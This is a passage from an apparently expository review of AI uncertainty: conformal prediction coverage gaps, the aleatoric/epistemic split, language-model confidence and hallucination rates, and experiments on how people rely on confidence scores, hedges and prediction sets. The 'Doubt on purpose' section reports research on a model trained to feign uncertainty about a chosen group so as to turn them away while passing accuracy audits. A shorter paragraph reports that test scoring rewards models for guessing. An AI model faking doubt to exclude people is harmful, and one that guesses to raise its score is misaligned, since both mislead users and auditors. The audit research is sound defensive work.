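Conformal guarantees fail under distribution shift as well. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, built five classifiers for chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in India and tested them on 97 patients in Boston. The target coverage was 90%. Actual coverage was 80% to 98% on Indian test patients and 21% to 25% on Boston patients.

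This was a harsh test because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data, and because far fewer patients had the disease (23.7% instead of 62.5%). A program that diagnosed kidney disease in everybody would have had a coverage of 23.7% in Boston, so the classifiers were probably diagnosing it in nearly everybody. Doctors could not have seen the problem from the prediction sets, since four of the five classifiers gave a single answer for at least 80% of the patients.

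### Averages that hide groups

Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, can be 90% overall when it is 94% for nine-tenths of patients and 54% for the rest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found this kind of gap in a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% corrupted images. Standard conformal prediction met its 90% target overall, but coverage was lower for images on which the classifier was unreliable.

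The gap was far larger in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 106,488 intensive-care patients from 82 hospitals to predict who would die in hospital. With one type of classifier, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have covered more than 89% of patients but none of those who died.

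You et al. raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8% by setting separate thresholds for each outcome and level of predicted risk. But the prediction sets then contained both "dies" and "survives" for 63.7% of patients. These sets reflect more accurately what the classifier can distinguish, but they give a doctor nothing to act on for most patients.

Such gaps also make overall coverage depend on the mix of patients. Suppose coverage is 16% for patients who die and 98% for those who survive. If 10% of patients die, overall coverage is about 90%. If a hospital takes sicker patients and 20% die, overall coverage falls to about 82%, even though the classifier works as well as before for each outcome. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that developers easily overlook this kind of shift because the images may look the same.

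Patients would like the 90% to apply to each of them personally, but no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its answers are uninformative. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) set out this result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* and credit it to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal prediction as giving this guarantee.

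Suppose, for example, that a method predicts the width of a tumour from measurements on a continuous scale. Nobody in the calibration data has exactly the same measurements as the new patient, so the data can't rule out that people with exactly her measurements have tumours of a very different width. An interval guaranteed to be right for 90% of such people, however their tumour widths are distributed, has to allow for every width, so its expected length is infinite. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes allows a finite interval, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

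Barber and colleagues also examined the weaker aim of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A hospital can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members (0.5% ÷ 10%). But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

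The hospital can get practical coverage guarantees for groups it names in advance. The simplest method, described in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sorts the calibration cases by group and computes a separate threshold for each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that achieves exact coverage for any finite list of groups, including overlapping ones such as women under 40 and women with dense tissue.

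These methods need enough data from every group. With a 90% target and only eight calibration cases, the usual rule calls for the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every set for that group has to contain both answers. Nine cases are enough for the guarantee, but coverage can still vary a lot depending on which nine the hospital has. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the coverage error of its group-wise method shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases.

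A group can also have the right coverage overall but not at any one hospital. If patients without a recorded blood test get 84% coverage at one hospital and 96% at another with the same number of such patients, the pooled coverage is exactly the 90% target. You et al. found that such cancellation matters in practice. Their method calibrated patients with and without a certain measurement separately. For one type of classifier, it cut the larger of the two groups' coverage errors from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points when they pooled all the hospitals, but by less than half a point when they looked at each hospital separately.

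### Are there really two kinds of uncertainty?

If the uncertainty about a woman's scan is labelled mostly epistemic, the hospital may decide to collect more scans like hers. This is worth the money only if the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is reliable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that it generally isn't, and that researchers have given the two terms more meanings than two words can distinguish. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for several quantities that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and the average entropy of an ensemble's members.

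Software can compute the average entropy, but not the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the first is only an estimate of the second, and that it can be far off when data are scarce. Suppose a classifier is given a scan with a new kind of mark and assigns equal probability to every cancer rate from 0% to 100%. It predicts a 50% chance of cancer, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy averaged over all those rates is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits as the epistemic part. If the mark always means cancer, more data would remove the whole bit. If it means cancer exactly half the time, more data would remove nothing. The estimate of 0.28 bits is a reasonable average over the possible rates, but it is wrong in both of these cases.

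Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss one should expect from the best available action. With the losses in the screening example, a woman with probability p of cancer has an uncertainty of

min(100p, 1 − p).

Suppose a radiologist is deciding whether to call a woman back for more tests, and missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The expected loss from the better choice is greatest when the probability of cancer is 1/101, where the two choices are equally good. At 50% it is only about half as large, because calling her back is clearly better. Entropy, by contrast, is greatest at 50%. Two people who face different decisions should therefore not always use the same measure of uncertainty.

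On this view, the reducible part is how much one expects the uncertainty to fall after collecting new data, and one has to specify which data. That resolves Young's example of the two scanners, where a scan from B can reduce the doubt but scans from A can't. A hospital can't collect unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a realistic amount.

In the best-known defence of the split, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue that a single probability can't express an important difference. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% that is very uncertain because she has little data. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately.

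The forecaster's two situations do differ, which is consistent with Bickford Smith and colleagues' argument. Their experiments also give some support to the usual epistemic measure. When the researchers used it instead of total uncertainty to choose which cases to label next, models learned faster, although total uncertainty better predicted how far the doubt would eventually fall. They suggest that the measure is a fair guide to what a model would learn from the next few labels. So it seems sensible for developers to use the split when they choose what data to collect, but not for a hospital to show a radiologist "0.28 bits epistemic" as though it were a fact about the patient.

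### Confidence in language models

Developers can get a confidence estimate from a language model in several ways, and the results may differ. The method that takes the least computation is to read the token probabilities, which the model computes for each word or piece of a word that it might write next. These probabilities apply to particular wordings, so if a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", each looks uncertain even though the answer is the same. Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to calibrated after its initial training on text, and clearly less calibrated after the further training that made it a helpful assistant.

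Semantic entropy does not count different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, as an ensemble does when all its members rely on the scanner's label.

Users can ask a model to state its confidence even when the company hides the token probabilities. However, the model generates this figure as text, and it need not match the model's accuracy. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and used it to compare stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. The models tested consistently overstated their confidence. When OpenAI asked each question 100 times, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and the two roughly matched for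 o1-preview, the best-calibrated model. Those models are now old, so the result shows how the methods can differ rather than how today's models perform.

Training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before they reason through a problem and again afterwards. The two can reasonably differ, since reasoning may show that a problem is easier than it first seemed. After training on mathematics, the models were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions, and they did not achieve this by giving every answer a similar, average confidence. Some other methods were slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones but had larger calibration errors. A developer who only wants to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a person might prefer one of those methods, but not a developer who needs answers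 given 80% confidence to be correct about 80% of the time. Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained imperfect, and the paper treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme departure from the training data.

Many users never see a confidence estimate, so it matters whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with the hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test. The rate is the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum-effort setting. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that refused every question would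 score a perfect 0%, so the hallucination rate, like calibration, needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy.

One explanation for the guessing, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that developers reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that learns to maximise its score learns to guess every time. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering. This is positive only when p exceeds 75%, so the model does best by declining whenever it is less sure than that.

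The account is convincing because it relies on simple arithmetic and on a scoring practice that anyone can check. But it doesn't explain why some leading models guess so much more often than others. Companies probably have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

### Doubt on purpose

A company can also make a model appear unsure about people the company doesn't want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them to a review so slow and demanding that many give up.

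To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues trained models normally and then continued the training with a different goal for a chosen group. For most people, the goal was still a confident, correct answer. For the chosen group, it was an almost even spread over the possible answers, with a small bonus ε for the correct one. If there are C possible answers, the correct one gets a target probability of

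ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/C. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The model still favours the right answer, but a lender that requires, say, 75% confidence would turn away nearly everyone in the group.

In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the cases. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the change. The overall calibration error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, a level many developers would still consider good.

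Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor check calibration error separately at each confidence level. The lender's model is about 60% confident for people on whom it is right 94% of the time, which should show up as underconfidence near 60%. The lender may want to keep its model secret, so the check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets the lender prove how well calibrated its model is without revealing the model. The proof took less than half a second per case for the loan model, but more than five minutes per image for a model that estimates age from faces.

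A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often miscalibrated by accident. The check can also miss real manipulation. In the loan test, the error at the targeted confidence level was only 11 points, although the gap between 94% and 60% is 34 points, probably because that level also included applicants about whom the model was rightly unsure, which lowered the measured error. An auditor who suspected discrimination against a particular group could measure the model's calibration on that group separately.

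Detecting the manipulation requires data on the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group from the auditor's reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who lets the lender supply the data therefore has to trust the lender to include applicants it may be trying to avoid.

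## How do people act on a model's stated uncertainty?

People usually follow a model more often when it states high confidence than when it expresses doubt. The effect on the accuracy of their decisions depends on what information they have that the model lacks, and on whether the model expresses doubt in the cases it gets wrong.

Experiments measure attitude, reliance and accuracy, and a display of the model's uncertainty can change one without changing the others. Attitude is what people say about a system, such as how confident they are in its answer. Researchers usually measure reliance by how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Accuracy is how often the person's final answer is right.

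### What an ideal user would do

Suppose a radiologist and the classifier disagree about a woman's scan, and the classifier is 60% confident. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the radiologist should go with whichever is more likely to be right. That means following the classifier if the radiologist is right 50% of the time on such cases, but not if the radiologist is right 75% of the time.

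If the classifier and the better radiologist make their mistakes independently, the chance that the classifier is right and she is wrong is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. So when they disagree, the classifier has a 0.15 / 0.45, or one-in-three, chance of being right. Under the earlier screening rule, where a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should still call the woman back whichever of them suspects cancer.

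Besides what the screen shows, an ideal user therefore needs to know how often she is right on such cases and whether she and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

She may also know things about the patient that the classifier doesn't. Hullman and colleagues point out that arguments for showing people a model's confidence often tacitly assume that those people have no such information. In that case, a calibrated probability is all they need, and automating the decision would usually give the best results. But when people do know something extra, the calibrated probability may be the wrong one to use. For example, suppose a third of the women given a 60% probability of cancer recently injured the breast, which can leave marks that resemble cancer. If 20% of these women and 80% of the others have cancer, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at 60%, but a radiologist who has asked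 about injuries should use 20% or 80%, depending on the answer.

Hullman and colleagues also warn against judging decisions only by how they turn out. A doctor who treats the most probable diagnosis has made a good decision even if the patient has something rarer. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, but most of the experiments described below only count right answers, so they treat all mistakes as equally bad.

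### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a sensible person can be unable to make the best use of a perfectly calibrated model. A sensible person here is one who never becomes less inclined to act when her own confidence or the model's rises and all else stays equal.

The following invented case shows how this can happen. The table divides 400 women into cells of 100 and gives the share in each cell who have cancer.

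| | Classifier gives 40% | Classifier gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist doubts it is cancer | 10% | 80% |
| Radiologist suspects cancer | 70% | 40% |

The classifier is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 women it gives a 40% chance of cancer have it, as do 120 of the 200 it gives 60%. The radiologist's judgement is also informative, since cancer is more common among the women she suspects (55%) than among the rest (45%). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to report cancer in the two cells above 50%, which leads to 100 mistakes. But under this policy, a woman the radiologist suspects is reported as having cancer if the classifier gives 40%, and not if it gives 60%. Nobody would do this without having seen the table. The best policy that a sensible person could adopt is to report cancer for everyone except the women at 40% whom the radiologist doesn't suspect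 (the top left cell), which leads to 120 mistakes.

Something like this could happen if the radiologist and the classifier both mistake old surgical scars for tumours, so that many of the women they both suspect of having cancer are in fact healthy.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence "human-aligned" if the outcome never becomes less likely as the model's confidence and the person's own confidence both rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the classifier separately for each level of the radiologist's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The screen would then show the four percentages in the table. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if no violation of alignment is larger than 2 percentage points, some sensible policy comes within 5 points of the best possible accuracy. This method requires the radiologist to record her own judgement before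 she sees the classifier's, and the hospital to have enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

The proof shows that such situations can exist, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records, first alone and then after seeing a classifier's confidence. On all four tasks, people moved further towards an answer when the classifier was more confident in it. People with the classifier did better than the classifier alone only on the city photographs, where violations of alignment were rarest. This pattern fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers themselves advise caution about the conclusion.

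Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which 21 cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, players saw too many black cards when red was more likely than the AI's confidence suggested, and too many red cards when red was less likely.

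When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. However, the groups also saw different selections of cards, so they may have started from different kinds of mistake. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence. Players in this group ended up with the best guess only about 2 points more often than the poorly aligned group, and even that small gain was uncertain for players whose first guess was poor.

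The correction removed only part of the misalignment, reducing the largest violation from 20 points to 12, and the researchers expect a fuller correction to help more. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets people learn the best policy more efficiently, but the measured benefit of realigning a model has been small so far.

### Confidence scores that change reliance but not accuracy

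A classifier's confidence can lead people to rely on it more selectively without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each individual, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000.

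After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant worked through 40 more. They made a prediction, saw information from the model, and chose between their own prediction and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten it was correct about similar people. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75%.

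Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often than those who didn't, almost entirely in cases where the model was over 80% confident. When confidence was below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. Participants who didn't see the confidence switched about equally often at every level. Displaying confidence had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to delegate a case to the model without seeing its prediction. The display helped people match their reliance to the model's confidence, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

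Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model and the participants found the same cases hard. When the model was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching to its prediction. When it was unsure, their own predictions were no better than the model's. This explanation fits the ideal-user benchmark, though the study did not test it directly. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so anyone who knew only those averages should have followed the model every time. Using one's own judgement when a model is 55% confident helps only if that judgement is right more than 55% of the time.

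Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model. In half of the conditions, participants had information about marital status that the model lacked, and they knew this. It made no clear difference to how often they followed the model. But the extra information probably helped little, since the model was 83% accurate on ordinary test data without it and 84% accurate with it. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

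People can also misjudge their own reliability, which they need to know to decide when to follow a model. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She will overrule a model that is 70% confident, although she should follow it. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with a similar income-prediction task and found that people relied on the AI less appropriately when their confidence didn't match whether they were right.

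Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of calibrating people's confidence instead of the model's: asking them to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat each prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback both worked, but people found the former more demanding and liked it less. In a final experiment with AI advice, people whose confidence had been recalibrated rejected fewer correct suggestions and performed better, but they did not accept fewer wrong ones.

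### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set gives people several answers instead of one answer with a percentage. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps people when the set's size reflects the model's uncertainty. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence as, for example, a person or a place.

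For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which was smaller when the model was more certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often. Participants saw that rate and learned the right answer after each case.

People with adaptive sets were more accurate than people with fixed ones on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of participants' scores, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed sets. Compared with having no help, adaptive sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Adaptive sets did not consistently make people faster.

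Adaptive sets were also smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so size alone could explain some of the benefit. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a looser procedure that raised the average size from 2.49 to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with both procedures when the sets were the same size, but the looser one produced fewer single-answer sets. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from single-answer sets, which show people the model's answer when the model is most confident.

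The model alone was right 67.2% of the time on emotions and 91.1% on names, more often than people were even with adaptive sets. On these two tasks, a user without extra knowledge would have done best to ignore the set and ask for the model's first choice. On objects, even unaided people were more accurate than the model, which was right 83.3% of the time, and adaptive sets improved their accuracy further. This is the study's best evidence that people and a model can correct each other's mistakes.

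Participants with adaptive sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the set contained the right answer. On the object task, they chose from the set 95% of the time, and the stated coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that adaptive sets may show people more clearly when to trust them. But matching the two rates doesn't in itself show good judgement, because choosing outside the set in 6% of cases helps only if those are the cases where the set is wrong.

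### What to do with a set

Hullman and colleagues object that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. A calibrated probability is enough to make a decision once one knows how bad each mistake would be, but a set does not show which of its members is more credible. The researchers describe several strategies people might follow, some drawn from interviews with people who had used such sets.

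The earlier set, with 90% coverage, contained carcinoma and fibroadenoma but not a cyst. Before seeing it, the radiologist might have put the chances at 20% for carcinoma, 30% for fibroadenoma and 50% for a cyst.

- She could use the set to check her own view. One version gives the set's members a total of 90%, divided in proportion to her earlier estimates, and the cyst the remaining 10%. Carcinoma then gets 36% and fibroadenoma 54%.
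- She could use the set to narrow the options and treat its members as equally likely, at 50% each.
- She could prepare for the worst case in the set and act as if the woman had carcinoma.

If she wants to name the most likely diagnosis, the first strategy points to fibroadenoma and the second gives a tie. The classifier gave carcinoma a probability of 50% and fibroadenoma 40%, but the set doesn't show these numbers. The first strategy also misuses the 90% figure, which is an average over patients.

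An ideal user would instead need to know how often each diagnosis had turned out to be right when this set appeared. The hospital could work that out from past cases, but it would then have a probability for each diagnosis and could show those directly. Sets are clearly the right format for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, but Hullman and colleagues say a particular job may not require that. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's probabilities and its ranking of the answers, so their experiment can't settle whether sets are better than probabilities in general.

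Professionals can also misread uncertainty shown as a range. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a tool that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and how many will be absent, with 95% prediction intervals around the forecasts. Nurses and shift planners who tried it often misinterpreted the intervals, and the uncertainty information made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but not if the planner has misunderstood the interval. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and others in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as 8 cases out of 10.

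### "I'm not sure, but..."

Language models can express doubt in words, and how people respond depends on the wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group answered without AI. The others saw answers that they were told came from an AI search engine, and could also follow its links or search the web.

Half of the AI's answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

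| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Compared with the AI without hedges, first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on all four measures, but impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of them. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, though they rated its competence and honesty about the same with and without hedges.

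Hedges made people more accurate even when they were random. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so accuracy would not have changed if agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally. People must therefore have become better at rejecting the wrong ones. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that overreliance on incorrect answers had fallen.

The likely reason is that hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Yet their accuracy was almost the same for both, at about 76% and 74%. The hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers, including those that sounded certain. If so, the hedges worked more like a general warning than a signal about a particular answer.

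People without AI were the most accurate, though Kim and colleagues did not test whether they differed significantly from the group that saw first-person hedges. The people without AI also took less time than those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. These results are weak evidence about today's AI systems. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, which much better models have since replaced, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the AI's answers would be wrong.

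Whether to copy the design, in which the model hedges at random, depends partly on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a user without it is right 70% of the time. If random hedges lead the user to ignore the model on a tenth of the questions, overall accuracy falls by 0.1 × (95 − 70) = 2.5 points. Random hedging can help people who use an inaccurate model, but it can harm people who use an accurate one unless it leads them to check the answers properly.

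How often people rely on an answer also varies greatly with the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 responses, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. Still, a developer who wants a phrase to convey 80% confidence can't assume that readers will take it that way.

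Moderately confident AI responses can be more persuasive than highly confident ones. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people's ratings, but were less likely to make them change sides.

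Wu and colleagues also found that people moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. They did this more when the AI sounded unsure, and often because they had misunderstood its position. A study that records only whether people accept an answer would miss most of these changes. But a larger change in belief is not necessarily an improvement, since the AI may be wrong, and an opinion has no right answer to check against.

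### Marking the doubtful parts

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others, so it seems sensible to show which parts are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in four groups of 48. Like Kim and colleagues, they used eight difficult medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them.

Four groups saw answers with the same wording. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the AI's main claim, with an uncertainty score for each. The fourth saw the less certain words in the answer shaded in red.

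Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on half the questions, the gains and losses in people's accuracy roughly cancelled out.

The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but they checked less when they had it. They opened one of the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own final answers, with an average rating of 3.96 out of 5 instead of 4.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without going elsewhere. One participant said that the AI had already summarised all the key information. This is a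 worrying reason not to check, because the same model produced the answer, the arguments and their scores.

None of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. The model was GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. They suggest that overconfident estimates may be one reason accuracy did not improve.

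The three displays differed in the source of their estimates as well as their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used confidence that the model had stated. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since developers use different methods for different levels of detail. But it means the experiment can't show whether people reacted to the detail, the estimates or the graphics.

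### When the doubt is in the wrong place

Accurate uncertainty doesn't reliably improve decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite experiments by Vodrahalli and others in which people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated confidence than with calibrated confidence. This could happen if people give the model's estimate too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of cancer is 20%, the classifier correctly gives 70%, and she moves only halfway, to 45%. If missing a cancer and raising a false alarm are equally bad, she should decide for cancer above 50%, so she wrongly decides against it. If the classifier had shown an exaggerated 90%, she would have moved to 55% and decided correctly.

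Exaggerating the figure would mislead anyone who believed it, though, and people who noticed the exaggeration would probably start to discount the figure. Kim and colleagues describe contrary evidence from Radensky and others, who varied how well calibrated a music recommender's confidence was. Well-calibrated confidence increased people's trust the most, without encouraging overreliance.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the clearest test of well-placed and badly placed doubt, using a puzzle. A person who can see a target pattern describes the pieces it needs, and an AI picks them from 24 similar-looking ones. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may choose the wrong one. In the experiment, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges, judged whether the AI had picked the right piece, and indicated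 how they would respond.

When people saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and told right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of doubt to messages about wrong moves. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones, which is the kind of selective reliance an ideal user would show. However, the researchers added the doubt knowing which moves were wrong, and no real system has that information.

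In another version, Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which they obtained by asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one. People deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The AI's uncertainty was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

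A model's uncertainty responds to some causes of error but not to others. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which newer OpenAI models have since superseded. When instructions went from very specific to vague, the models' uncertainty increased and their error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Adding similar pieces that the models could confuse raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but their uncertainty hardly changed.

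The models also left most of their uncertainty unstated, asking for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of instructions. Making them ask more often would help with vague instructions but much less with the similar pieces, because the models expressed little uncertainty about those even when the researchers asked for it.

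## Do people decide better with confidence, with reasons, or with both?

Experiments have not shown that people generally decide better with an AI's reasons than with its confidence score, or better with both than with the score alone. A confidence score tends to make people follow a model more often when it is more likely to be right. Reasons often make people agree with a model more, or feel surer of their decisions, even when the model is wrong. The clearest exception comes from law-school admission questions, on which people did much better with AI-written explanations than with probabilities.

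Many earlier studies compared explanations only with an AI's answer alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. On both tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and a rule explaining it were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. That comparison doesn't show whether explanations improve decisions more than confidence estimates do.

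### Reasons instead of a score

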